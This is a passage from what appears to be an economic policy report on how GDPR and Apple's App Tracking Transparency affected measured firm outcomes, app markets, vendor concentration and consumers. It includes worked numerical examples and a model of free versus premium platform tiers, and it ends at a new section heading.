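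A customer who refuses consent to tracking may still book a hotel, but the booking may go unrecorded. Data that a privacy rule restricts can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to measure the rule's effects. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, examined 1,084 online firms that used Adobe's software to record visits and sales. After GDPR's deadline, recorded page views and recorded revenue from EU users both fell by 12 per cent.

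Suppose Adobe had recorded 1,000 orders a month for one of these firms and now records 880. Recorded orders equal real orders multiplied by the share that the software is allowed to record. The firm may have lost 120 orders, or it may have lost none while 12 per cent of its buyers refused to be recorded. It may also have lost 40 orders and the right to record about 8 per cent of the rest, since 960 × 0.917 ≈ 880. The same fall could be a serious loss of business or a gain in privacy with no lost sales. Goldberg explained in an article for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that the worrying case is the one where real outcomes suffer and recording stays the same.

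Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver split the 12 per cent into real and recording effects. In the abstract of an earlier version (2022), they report small reductions in page views and revenue from people who arrived through display advertisements or marketing emails. Frey and Presidente, citing this research, put the effect on revenue at only 0.6 per cent. Display advertising and email both rely on personal data, so these losses suggest that GDPR weakened targeting, though not by much in its first months. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver also warned in the 2022 abstract that the damage might grow as enforcement and compliance increased.

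Records that don't depend on consent avoid the problem. A shop must record its orders to deliver the goods, and its bank statements and tax returns also show its sales. The right data source depends on the rule being studied. ATT did not distort Google Analytics data, but Google Analytics would be a poor way to measure the effect of GDPR, because GDPR lets visitors refuse to be recorded.

### Apps and start-ups

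Company accounts also miss businesses that close or never open. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and reduced the entry of new ones by 47.2 per cent.

Even if GDPR caused the whole decline, counting apps cannot separate compliance costs from the cost of lost targeting. Imagine a game that would earn its developer another €400 from advertising. If compliance costs €500, the developer will withdraw the game and the app count will fall by one. The same will happen if compliance costs only €200 but the loss of targeted advertising cuts the game's future earnings to €100.

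The team's survey of 650 German developers in October 2019 is more useful here. When asked about the challenges of compliance, 85 per cent mentioned administrative burdens and 48 per cent additional costs. Among developers who earned money from advertising, 38 per cent reported lower revenue, as did almost all who sold data to other companies. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Administrative burdens were therefore a more common complaint than lost revenue, though the survey doesn't show which cost developers more money. It also covered only developers who were still in business.

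Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then began its first large removal of outdated apps. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in one day about eight weeks before GDPR took effect. Apple already removed old apps routinely, and its store shrank by only about a tenth in the quarters after GDPR, much as it had before.

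Google's clear-out is a strong objection to the claim that GDPR drove apps out of the market, but a weaker one to the claim that it reduced the number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, which the clear-out cannot explain. Entry had started falling in both stores before GDPR took effect, which might be because developers saw the law coming or because the app business was slowing down generally. Without a clean comparison group, the figures cannot show whether GDPR caused the fall.

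Jia, Jin and Wagman found that GDPR also reduced venture capital and angel investment in technology companies, and Johnson reports that funding fell most for ventures that relied heavily on data. The larger drop could reflect either lost data or compliance costs, because these ventures also have the most records to audit and protect. Investors may also have moved money from European start-ups to other investments rather than investing less overall.

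### Objections and interests

Most of these studies cover only the first year or two after GDPR took effect. The February 2026 revision of the cloud study ends its main analysis in March 2020 to exclude the pandemic. Extending it by three quarters suggests that the fall in data use began to level off in late 2020 and early 2021. The data on profits, cloud use and apps all end well before July 2023, when the EU's top court narrowed the legal grounds for combining users' data without consent. They therefore provide little evidence of how much the stricter reading reduces firms' targeting.

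Weak early enforcement of GDPR tends to make its measured cost smaller than the cost of a rule that everyone obeys. Demirer and colleagues found that firms in countries with stricter regulators cut their data by a further 6 percentage points in the second year, but this difference could be due to chance. Some comparison firms outside the EU also followed GDPR's rules, which tends to reduce the measured cost too.

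CNIL, the French data protection regulator, argues that the literature makes GDPR look worse than it is. Its *GDPR* (2025), a concept paper for an academic conference, points out that much of the research covers advertising technology, where costs are unusually high, and that few researchers have measured benefits to firms, such as better cybersecurity, or to consumers. Both criticisms are fair, because a study that counts only costs cannot show whether a rule was worthwhile, and results from advertising companies don't carry over to a furniture maker.

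CNIL also argues that a country cannot have both high compliance costs and weak enforcement. This is less convincing, because some firms may spend heavily while others ignore the law. In interviews for *Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025), industry experts said that large firms bore the full cost while some small ones did not comply.

The experts also said that the heaviest burden was continually interpreting and applying the law, rather than buying technology. If they are right, the costs continued after 2019, although the profit figures suggest they ended then. A regulator would then save firms more by writing clear rules than by subsidising software. But interviews cannot show how large the costs are, and people who work on compliance may notice them more than others do.

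Amazon, which was fined €746 million under GDPR, paid for the Decarolis and Firullo report, and the law firm Clifford Chance wrote its legal overview. The bank Citi funded Frey and Presidente's work, and the cloud study has a co-author at Microsoft Research. CNIL has an interest on the other side because it enforces the law it is defending. The statistical studies at least publish methods that others can check. The interview evidence depends more on whom the researchers chose to ask, so Amazon's funding is a stronger reason for caution there.

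## How to check whether large platforms gain

A rule that makes every firm lose business can still raise the largest firm's market share, because share depends on how much a firm loses compared with its rivals. Suppose websites buy advertising software from one large vendor with 80 contracts and ten small vendors with 12 each, so the large vendor has 40 per cent of the 200 contracts. After a privacy rule, the large vendor loses 10 per cent of its contracts and each small vendor loses 25 per cent. The large vendor now has 72 of the remaining 162 contracts, or 44 per cent.

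Economists often measure such changes with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. It runs from near zero, when many tiny firms share a market, to 10,000 for a monopoly. In this example it rises by 17 per cent, from 1,960 to 2,284.

### Why large firms may lose less

Large platforms hold first-party data, meaning detailed records of what people do in the platforms' own services. ATT did not restrict this data, so Meta could still see which running videos a woman watched on Instagram. A small advertising network with no popular app of its own depended on data from other companies' apps, and ATT cut off most of that data on iPhones.

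GDPR covers first-party data too, but *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) argues that the regulation makes sharing data with another company riskier than using it in-house. A company that shares data has to tell its users, and it may be jointly liable if the recipient breaks the law.

Large platforms may also get consent more easily. Most internet users have used a Google service, so Google can ask nearly everyone, and a single consent can cover many products. A small vendor has to ask people who have never heard of it, usually through someone else's website.

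A large vendor can also seem safer to business customers. A website may be liable for what its vendors do with visitors' data but can rarely check their practices, so it may prefer a vendor with enough lawyers to keep both of them out of legal trouble.

### Website vendors after GDPR

Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors and play videos. A visitor's browser contacts each vendor's servers directly, so researchers can list a site's vendors by loading the page.

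Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used. They scanned the sites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made them look like a visitor in France. In the week after GDPR took effect, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4, and market concentration, measured by the HHI, rose by 17 per cent. Google's share of all links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8 to 31.9 per cent, although fewer sites used its products. The share of sites using Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78 to 72 per cent. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6 per cent.

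Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from a year before GDPR to six months after. They found that the HHI, a measure of market concentration, rose by only 1.7 per cent, and that Google's overall share grew by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 per cent. Google gained most in analytics, where its share rose by 1.4 points from 39.4 per cent. It lost 1.7 per cent of its analytics links, while the average rival lost 2.6 per cent. In video players, its share fell by 1.1 points.

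The two studies defined a firm differently, but this does not explain the gap between 17 and 1.7 per cent. Johnson and colleagues counted each Google product as a separate vendor, whereas Peukert and colleagues treated them as one firm. Combining the products in Johnson and colleagues' data would make the rise larger, because Google's share would contribute 829 points to the index before GDPR (28.8²) and 1,018 after.

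A more likely reason is where the data were collected. Peukert and colleagues used data collected from California, and about 62 per cent of their sites had neither an owner nor an audience in the EU, so GDPR did not apply to those sites. The scans from France are a better guide to what EU residents encountered.

Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, studied a longer period and reached a different conclusion. They compared publishers subject to GDPR with publishers that were not, and found no rise in concentration.

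| | Johnson and colleagues | Peukert and colleagues | Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 27,303 | 110,706 | 294 |
| End of data | December 2018 | November 2018 | December 2019 |
| Change in vendors or trackers per site | −15% after one week | −8% at once, for EU sites with EU audiences | −15% on average |
| Change in concentration | +17% after one week | +1.7% | No rise found |

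Miller and colleagues estimate that GDPR reduced the number of trackers per EU publisher by 3.9. Trackers from large providers fell by 2.4 per site. The change for small providers was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show they lost nothing. If every tracker belongs to one group or the other, the estimates imply a fall of about 1.5 per site for small providers. The result also depends heavily on the comparison group, whose trackers more than doubled, from 9 to 19 per site.

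### How long the effect lasted, and what caused it

By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration in the scans from France had returned to their earlier levels. The exception was advertising, where sites still used 6 per cent fewer vendors than before GDPR and the market was 6 per cent more concentrated.

Sites may have brought vendors back because there had been no fines yet in this industry and they saw little risk, so the recovery doesn't show that competition recovers on its own. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6 per cent a year before GDPR, and without a clean comparison group Johnson and colleagues could not separate that growth from the effect of the law. A temporary rise in concentration is therefore well supported, but a lasting one is uncertain even in advertising. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, says only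 that GDPR "may have" caused greater concentration. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) reports that the distribution of trackers in British Android apps hardly changed.

In the scans, concentration rose by 19 per cent among vendors likely to use personal data and by 6 per cent among the others, so large vendors' advantage was greatest where the law applied most directly. Concentration rose about as much on sites with consent software (20 per cent) as on sites without it (17 per cent). However, consent screens in 2018 rarely named the vendors, and many sites loaded the vendors' code before the visitor had answered. Large firms may gain more from a rule that makes people choose which companies to trust.

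Sites with a small share of EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly EU visitors. This is also consistent with fear of liability, because GDPR fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a site with few EU visitors risked a large fine for little business.

That explains why sites cut vendors, but not why they kept Google. Sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Yet Google and Facebook had stayed out of the industry's shared system for passing on users' consent, which made them harder to use lawfully. Sites may have kept Google because it earned them more money rather than because it seemed safer.

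All these studies count links between websites and vendors, not money. A vendor with fewer customers can still earn more if it raises its prices. Johnson and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of company filings suggesting that Google's and Facebook's revenues grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market in 2018. To find out whether large platforms gained, a regulator needs data on prices and revenue as well as market share.

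### Who gained from ATT

Advertisers that relied on Meta moved some spending to Google after ATT. Aridor and colleagues estimate that Google's share of these advertisers' budgets rose by 4.8 to 6.7 percentage points relative to other advertisers. For a shop with an advertising budget of €10,000 a month, that is €480 to €670 a month.

A larger share of a budget doesn't always mean more revenue. Suppose ATT makes advertising less profitable and the shop cuts its budget to €7,500. If Google's share rises from 20 to 26 per cent, Google receives €1,950 a month instead of €2,000.

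Apple, which wrote ATT, also sells advertising. App developers can pay Apple to promote their apps in App Store search results. When a runner searches there for shoes, Apple can show her a shoe shop's app and record whether she downloads it. Both steps happen in Apple's store, so ATT doesn't apply.

Kollnig and colleagues cite reports that ATT greatly increased Apple's share of advertising on iPhones, but they did not measure this themselves. They found SKAdNetwork, Apple's system for telling advertisers whether their advertisements worked, in 82 per cent of the apps they studied after ATT. The system also shows Apple which advertisements a user has clicked. When one of the researchers asked about this, Apple did not deny that it might use the data for advertising, but said it would target only groups of at least 5,000 people. Apple therefore had a motive to favour its own advertising and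 the means to do so, but this does not show how much it earned as a result.

### The competition cases

France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy's authority fined it in December. Both objected that other companies' apps had to ask for consent twice, once through Apple's prompt and again to satisfy data protection law. The second request gives users another chance to refuse.

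Germany's Bundeskartellamt opened its case in June 2022. It was concerned that Apple's tracking rules did not affect Apple when it combined data from its own services, and it also objected to the design of the prompts. Tsai (2026), in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, quotes the writer Nick Heer, who noted that Apple put the button for refusing tracking at the top of the prompt for other companies' apps but the button for refusing personalised advertising at the bottom of its own.

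The case ended with the redesigned prompt rather than a fine. Besides dropping the word "tracking", Apple must remove a warning hand symbol and give developers up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). Developers may also combine Apple's request with the one data protection law requires. Reuters reported that a trustee will monitor the commitments. Apple still considers its original rules lawful, as Rechsteiner (2026) notes in *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage nach Druck des deutschen Bundeskartellamts*.

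The remedy may have drawbacks for users. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects longer and more complicated consent requests. More people may also agree to tracking, which would help Apple's competitors but weaken ATT's privacy protection.

In September 2026, lawyers brought a £2 billion claim against Apple in London on behalf of app developers. They allege that Apple gave its advertising business an advantage by imposing stricter requirements on other companies' apps than on its own services. Apple replied that it was "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers", according to reports quoted in *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit* (Tsai, 2026).

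Apple's reply is accurate in a narrow sense, because its definition of tracking applies to everyone and Meta benefits from the same exemption for first-party data. But the same definition can affect companies very differently. Apple runs the phone's operating system, the App Store and many popular apps, so it can collect within one company data that a small developer can get only from others. The regulators' complaint is partly about how Apple defined tracking, which can be a problem even if Apple applies the definition consistently to itself.

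### A check for conflicts of interest

Before adopting a restriction, a regulator should ask whether the people who write or administer it compete with the firms it binds. For GDPR the answer is no, because neither EU lawmakers nor data protection authorities sell advertising. Concentration among website vendors still rose, at least for a while, so a rule can favour large firms even when the people behind it have no conflict of interest.

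Apple had a conflict of interest when it wrote the ATT rules, but that doesn't make them a pretext. Kollnig and colleagues expect ATT to make tracking harder for smaller data brokers with invasive practices. Still, a conflict like this is a good reason for someone independent to check whether the definition of the restricted practice leaves out the rule-maker's own version of it, and whether the rule-maker's services face equally strict consent screens and penalties.

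The same conflict could arise with persuasive AI. Suppose an AI company supplies the model behind the shoe shop's sales chatbot and also runs its own assistant, where shops pay to be recommended. The company's terms of use forbid business customers from letting a chatbot pressure a hesitant buyer. This rule may protect buyers from manipulation, but it may also reduce the chatbot's sales and give the shop a reason to pay for recommendations in the assistant instead.

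If the ban is worded to cover only what business customers do, the company's own assistant could still use months of private conversations to push a sponsored shoe. Apple's definition of tracking similarly leaves out Apple's use of its own data.

If a regulator relies on AI companies to police their customers, it should require them to hold their own sponsored recommendations to the standard they apply to customers. It should also let businesses appeal enforcement decisions to someone outside the company. That person would need the company's enforcement records to check whether it suspends shops that advertise elsewhere more often than shops that buy its advertising.

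## How to trace the cost to consumers

Consumers don't buy advertising, but they may be worse off when it becomes less effective. A shop that spends more to find each customer may raise its prices, or close and leave people with less choice. A free app that earns less from advertising may start charging users or show them more ads. These changes may also do more harm to people with less money.

### Prices and choice

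Making advertising less effective can push prices up or down, depending on what the advertising did before. Suppose two shoe shops share 1,000 runners, who will each buy a pair from one of them. Each shop spends €5,000 on advertisements to take customers from its rival, which economists call business stealing, and the two campaigns cancel out. If a rule makes the advertisements useless, each shop saves €5,000. The higher profits may attract a third shop, whose competition brings prices down.

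Suppose some runners have sore feet and don't know that wider shoes exist. Advertisements bring them into the market, an effect economists call market expansion. If fewer runners see an advertisement, fewer buy, and shops that can no longer cover their rent close. The remaining shops have less competition and can charge more.

Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Advertising and Market Structure*, used ATT to find out which effect was larger in the United States. They took 1.4 million American advertisers on Facebook and Instagram and calculated what share of each one's spending before ATT had gone to users who later refused tracking. The share was 65 per cent in clothing retail and 31 per cent in telephone services. They then compared the most exposed tenth of industries with the least exposed tenth, using Meta's advertising records and government statistics on prices and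 business establishments (single places of business, such as one shop).

| Outcome | Most exposed industries relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Advertising spending on Meta | about −28% |
| Net exit of advertisers from Meta | about +50% |
| Number of business establishments | −1% |
| Producers' selling prices | +2.9% |

ATT hurt small advertisers more than large ones, although "small" here covers any that spent less than roughly $500,000 a year.

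Both theories predict lower spending on advertising, so the first two results don't show which effect is larger. The fall in the number of businesses and the rise in prices match what market expansion predicts, and Deisenroth and colleagues conclude that this effect dominates. Higher prices alone would be weaker evidence, because a shop that must pay €20 instead of €15 to win each customer may raise its price even if its advertisements only take customers from rivals.

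The team makes no claim about total welfare, and higher prices are partly a transfer from buyers to sellers. The number of establishments is also a poor measure of choice, because a shop that closes may have sold the same things as the shop next door.

Three of the five authors, Deisenroth, Manjeer and Sohail, worked at Meta, according to a Toulouse School of Economics conference programme (2025). A finding that privacy rules raise prices suits the company. The price and establishment figures are public, but the measure of exposure comes from Meta's internal records, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis.

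### The pandemic and the price estimate

The price estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption. Magnac (2025), in *Discussion of "Digital Advertising and Market Structure"*, warned that some other feature of an industry could affect both its exposure and its later prices. Selling physical goods is a likely candidate, because ATT arrived just as the pandemic was disrupting the supply of goods. The most exposed industries include clothing, baby products and sporting goods, while the least exposed include telephone services, cloud storage and ride sharing.

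Between April 2021, when ATT took effect, and April 2022, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded price rises of 16.3 per cent for goods and 8.1 per cent for services. If goods producers made up 35 per cent of the most exposed industries and none of the least exposed, this gap alone would produce a difference of 2.9 per cent between the two groups (0.35 × 8.2). The match is rough because the figure for goods includes food and energy, but an ordinary difference between industries could explain the whole result.

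Research on supply bottlenecks supports the same conclusion. *Global Supply Chain Disruptions and Inflation During the COVID-19 Pandemic* estimates that inflation in American manufacturers' prices would have been 20 percentage points lower in November 2021 if bottlenecks had followed their 2019 path. The worst-affected industries were motor vehicles, petroleum and basic metals rather than clothing, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Supply Chain Disruptions and Inflation During COVID-19* (2022). But a clothing maker can raise its prices even if it has no delays itself. Liberty Street Economics (2021) explains that when imports become more expensive, domestic producers face less competition and can charge more.

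The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. Magnac points out that ATT affected the comparison group too. In the six most exposed industries that Deisenroth and colleagues list, an average of 63 per cent of spending had gone to users who later refused tracking, against 34 per cent in the six least exposed. If prices rise in proportion to exposure, a gap of 2.9 per cent between the groups implies that ATT raised prices by about 6 per cent in the most exposed industries and 3 per cent in the least exposed. It is hard to believe that Apple's prompt made telephone services 3 per cent more expensive. Losing one establishment in a hundred would not normally let the others raise their prices by 3 per cent either.

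Even if the estimate is right, shelf prices may rise by less than 2.9 per cent. For retailers, the government's price index tracks the margin between what a shop pays for goods and what it charges, rather than the shelf price. If the shoe shop pays €60 for a pair and sells it for €80, a 2.9 per cent rise in its margin adds €0.58 to the price, compared with €2.32 for a 2.9 per cent rise in the shelf price.

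The fall in advertising on Meta is easier to accept than the price rise, because it fits the experiments and click rates that show Meta's advertisements getting worse. The price rise needs a test that separates it from the effects of the pandemic, such as a comparison between clothing makers that relied on Meta and those that didn't. Until someone runs such a test, a regulator could use 2.9 per cent as a pessimistic scenario but not as the expected cost to consumers.

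### What free apps and websites lose

Many publishers, the companies that run apps and websites, charge users nothing because they sell advertising space. *The Economic Value of User-Tracking for Publishers* (Laub, Miller and Skiera, 2024) estimates how much less advertisers pay when they can't track the person who will see the advertisement. The price was 18 per cent lower on 111 European websites in 2016 and 23 per cent lower in 10,526 apps in 2023. More than 90 per cent of publishers earned less from users whom advertisers couldn't track.

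Small publishers and those with a narrow subject lost less than large, general ones, contrary to the industry's fears. One likely reason is that a shoe shop can infer who reads a running magazine from its subject, but can't do the same for a general news site.

Other estimates vary widely. Laub and colleagues cite a Google experiment in which publishers lost 52 per cent of their revenue on average, and a figure of 70 per cent from Britain's competition authority. Academic studies of single, sophisticated publishers found losses of only 8 and 5.7 per cent. Such publishers can target ads using their own data or the subject of the page instead.

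A lower price for untracked users doesn't mean that total revenue falls by the same percentage, because advertisers couldn't track everyone before. PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads, four-year study finds* cites research suggesting that advertisers could track 72.6 per cent of American users before ATT and only 17.9 per cent afterwards. If a view by a trackable user is worth 1 and a view by anyone else 0.77, the average value of a view falls as follows:

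- before ATT: 0.726 × 1 + 0.274 × 0.77 = 0.937
- after ATT: 0.179 × 1 + 0.821 × 0.77 = 0.811

This is a fall of 13 per cent. App developers told the British authority that they had lost 25 to 30 per cent or more. The 13 per cent figure assumes that the two prices stay the same. The fall would be smaller if advertisers bid more for the few users they can still track, and larger if they took their budgets elsewhere.

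### How apps responded

A developer who loses revenue might charge for the app. Kesler tested this by comparing 583,834 apps in Apple's store with 901,182 in Google's from February to December 2021. According to PPC Land's account of the paper's July 2026 revision, ATT led about 7 more apps per 10,000 to charge for downloads and about 10 more to offer in-app purchases. The second figure is less reliable because the two stores were already on different trends before ATT. The average price of an app rose only from about $0.55 to $0.56.

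Kesler wrote in an earlier abstract of *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* that ATT "brings back paid apps", but conceded that the short-run effects were small. In the revised version, Kesler more accurately calls them economically negligible.

Developers might also have shown more advertisements. Kesler collected nearly 600,000 user reviews in December 2021 and another 854,237 in July 2025. One-star reviews that mentioned advertisements did not become more common during 2021. This evidence is indirect because people may put up with extra advertisements without writing a review, but a large increase in advertisements would probably have shown up in the reviews.

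The clearest change was in the data that apps collect themselves. Among apps that survived until 2025, the share disclosing that they collect data linked to a user's identity rose from 10.4 to 24.1 per cent. Part of the increase is better reporting, because many older apps had not yet filled in Apple's privacy labels in 2021. But in 2025 newer apps were also more likely than older ones to collect such data, especially names and email addresses. Some users may therefore have given apps a different kind of personal data instead of paying for them.

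*Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two stores, over 18 months around ATT's launch. The number of new apps in Apple's store fell by about 16 per cent relative to Google's, and the number of withdrawn apps rose by about 7 per cent. Most of the fall in new apps came right after the launch and reversed within weeks. Average user ratings hardly changed. The team concludes that developers adapted instead of leaving.

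Their claim that the effects were small depends partly on how they measure size. They divide each effect by the normal variation in the outcome and call the result trivial if it is below 0.3. The fall in new apps, at 0.38, was above that threshold. Developers also cut their use of tools that offer advertising space to several networks at once by about a fifth (0.041 from an average of 0.206 tools per app). This counts as trivial only because apps vary so much in how many of these tools they use. The study has no data on developers' profits, so it can't show whether they absorbed a loss that will eventually reduce what they offer.

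*Is data privacy a losing game?* (Duch-Brown, Genakos and Lyu, 2026) covers the top 5,000 games on iPhones and Android phones in the United States from 2020 to 2023. ATT increased iPhone games' revenue per user. Developers didn't raise prices or put more content behind a paywall, but they redesigned the menus of items that players can buy and released more major updates. Revenue figures can't show whether players who spent more found something they wanted or were pressed by the new menus into purchases they regretted. Fewer new games entered the market and it became more concentrated, so players may eventually have less choice.

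Some apps may also have become less useful. *A Dollar for Your Data* (Hueller, Novelli and colleagues) examined nearly 1,000 health and fitness apps and found that those most dependent on shared data cut their connections to other services after ATT. If the running app stops exchanging data with a user's watch, she loses a feature even though the app is still free.

The response may have been small partly because some developers kept the revenue. Kesler and co-authors (2025) checked whether 852 apps handled device identifiers as they had disclosed. About 40 per cent did not, and these apps earned at least 10 per cent more from advertising than they would have by complying. A better-enforced rule might therefore have larger effects on free apps than ATT did.

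### Why poorer users may lose more

Some platforms, such as YouTube, offer both a free version with advertisements and a paid version without them. In *Distributional Consequences of Privacy Regulation on Platforms*, Casner and Leisten (2026) model what happens when a privacy rule lowers the value of each advertising view. Both are economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, writing in a personal capacity. Their result is theoretical, and the numbers below are invented to illustrate it.

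A single platform offers a service worth 1 to everyone. People differ in their aversion to advertising, η, which is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. Each person's sensitivity to price is 2 − η. Richer people are assumed to mind advertisements more and prices less, so a high η stands for a high income. If the free version carries an advertising load a and the premium version costs p, a person receives

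- 1 − ηa from the free version
- 1 − (2 − η)p from the premium version.

People with η below some cutoff c choose the free version, and the rest pay. The platform earns the most by raising the load a and the price p until the person at the cutoff gets no net benefit from either version. Setting the two expressions to zero at η = c gives a = 1/c and p = 1/(2 − c).

Let v be the value of an advertising view to the platform. A share c − 0.5 of people use the free version and a share 1.5 − c pay, so the platform's profit is

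v(c − 0.5)/c + (1.5 − c)/(2 − c).

Moving the cutoff up slightly adds 0.5v/c² in advertising revenue for each unit of c and loses 0.5/(2 − c)² in subscriptions. Profit is highest where the two are equal, which gives

c = 2√v / (1 + √v).

When v is 1, the cutoff, the advertising load and the premium price are all 1. Suppose a privacy rule cuts v to 0.64. Since √0.64 = 0.8, the cutoff falls to 1.6/1.8, or 0.889. The advertising load rises to 1/0.889 = 1.125, and the premium price falls to 1/1.111 = 0.9. The platform makes the free version worse and the premium version cheaper because users who pay are now worth more to it than users who watch advertisements.

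| Aversion to advertising (η) | Benefit before | Benefit after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poorest) | 0.50, free | 0.44, free | −0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.20, free | 0.10, free | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.10, free | 0.01, premium | −0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.00, either | 0.10, premium | +0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.20, premium | 0.28, premium | +0.08 |
| 1.5 (richest) | 0.50, premium | 0.55, premium | +0.05 |

The 45 per cent of users with η below 0.947 lose, and the other 55 per cent gain. The largest losses fall on people just below the middle, some of whom switch to the premium version and are still worse off than before. The poorest lose less because they mind advertisements least.

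The average benefit rises slightly in this case, from 0.250 to 0.253, so the rule mainly shifts benefits from poorer users to richer ones. In Casner and Leisten's own example, where v falls from 1.75 to 0.9, the average benefit falls even though standard consumer surplus, which measures benefits in money, rises. The two measures differ because a richer person would pay more for the same improvement. A regulator who looks only at the money measure could miss the harm to poorer users.

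In the example, the platform gains little by changing the load and the price. Its profit falls from 1 to 0.83 with these changes, and would have fallen to 0.82 without them. A platform worried about annoying its users might not make the changes for so small a gain.

### What would reverse the result

The basic model's most important omission is that users may value the protection itself. Suppose the protection gives users of the free version an extra benefit z, for example because advertisers can no longer exploit what they know about them. The value of an advertising view to the platform, v, then falls, but people will accept more advertisements. Casner and Leisten show that the result reverses if v(1 + z) rises, which happens when the benefit to users outweighs the fall in v. The premium price then goes up, the poorest gain and the richest lose.

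When v falls from 1 to 0.64, a full reversal requires z above 0.5625 (1/0.64 − 1). Users would have to value the protection at more than half the worth of the whole service, a high bar for an ordinary privacy rule. The very poorest come out ahead once z exceeds about 0.105, although people in the middle still lose. Casner and Leisten therefore favour rules that stop harmful uses of data, such as malicious advertisers targeting vulnerable people, over rules that forbid collecting it.

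If people value privacy whichever version they use, the platform has no reason to change its ad load or price any further, and everyone benefits from the added privacy. This offsets some of the harm to poorer users. But surveys and experiments suggest that richer people value privacy more, which would widen the gap between rich and poor.

The result also depends on the choices people have. The platform changes nothing if it sells only one version before and after the rule, or if people who are undecided about the free version would leave rather than pay. With a third option that combines a lower price with some advertising, the poorest and upper-middle-income consumers lose, while lower-middle-income and the richest consumers gain. The model also includes only one platform. A rival with fewer advertisements would make it harder for the platform to show more.

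Kesler's reviews partly test the prediction about advertising load, and they don't support it. But they don't refute the model, because most apps are not large platforms with a free and a premium version. A direct test would compare the minutes of advertising per hour and the subscription price on YouTube or a similar service before and after a privacy rule.

Another theoretical argument suggests that poorer people have more to lose from a decline in free services. Advertisers recover their costs through the prices of their products, and richer people buy more of those products. *You Will* (2021), a model fitted to the American economy, implies that richer people pay a disproportionate share of the cost of digital advertising. Since everyone can use the free services it supports, advertising works partly like a subsidy from richer to poorer users.

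### Unusual tastes and thin records

Consumers may also lose because they no longer hear about products that suit them. *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Privacy Regulation for Consumer Marketing*, by Dubé, Bergemann and colleagues, argues that this harms people with unusual tastes most. A popular shoe sells without targeting because almost anyone who sees the advertisement might want it. But a shoe for runners with very wide feet may interest one person in 200, and its maker can't afford to advertise to the other 199. In Chicago Booth's shorter article *Data Privacy Laws May Cost Companies Billions*, Dubé and Lynch give the example of a Black woman looking for travel-size cosmetics that match her skin tone.

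The best evidence comes from online shops. Laub and colleagues report that, in a study of the Chinese shopping site Alibaba, product views fell by 33 per cent and the value of sales by 81 per cent when the home page couldn't use personal data to recommend products. Dubé and colleagues add that purchases of recommended products fell most among consumers with unusual tastes and for sellers of niche products. Shoppers could still search for what they wanted, so they probably lost less than the fall in sales suggests. The restriction was also stricter than ATT, which lets a shop use its own records of what customers do.

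Another study, of an online retailer, found that privacy restrictions in Safari and Chrome disproportionately harmed price-sensitive shoppers and niche sellers. This links the argument more directly to income, because people with little money tend to be more sensitive to price.

Dubé and colleagues also argue that privacy rules harm people companies know little about. They cite research that found data brokers, which collect and sell personal records, often had missing or wrong information about people with little wealth or education. A study found that the credit bureau Experian's database was 50 per cent less likely to contain information about Hispanic and Asian people than about white people. An advertiser that relies on such records may never show these people a good offer.

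This evidence shows that people with thin records are excluded, but not that privacy rules make the exclusion worse. If a broker has no record of a woman, a rule that stops it from selling records doesn't harm her. It may even help her, if advertisers go back to placing offers where anyone can see them. The rule harms her if it prevents companies from filling the gap in their records, or from using data on race and income that they need to discover that their software is leaving people like her out. Dubé and colleagues make both arguments, but they accept that a thin record can also protect people from surveillance.

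The effect on consumers also depends on who refuses tracking. Dubé and colleagues cite research on Facebook users in which richer, older and more educated people valued privacy more. If such people refuse tracking more often, a consent rule removes more data about the rich than about the poor, and poorer people keep more of their personalised offers. Under ATT, not many poorer people can have kept their offers this way, because about four in five users refused.

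Poorer people place a lower value on privacy, perhaps because they gain more from personalised offers and so have good reason to share their data, or perhaps because they don't know what companies do with it. Dubé and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. In the Facebook research, poorer and less educated people's answers depended more on how the question was worded, which suggests that many had no settled view. Their willingness to share data is therefore weak evidence that a privacy rule would leave them worse off.

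## How to count what consumers gain

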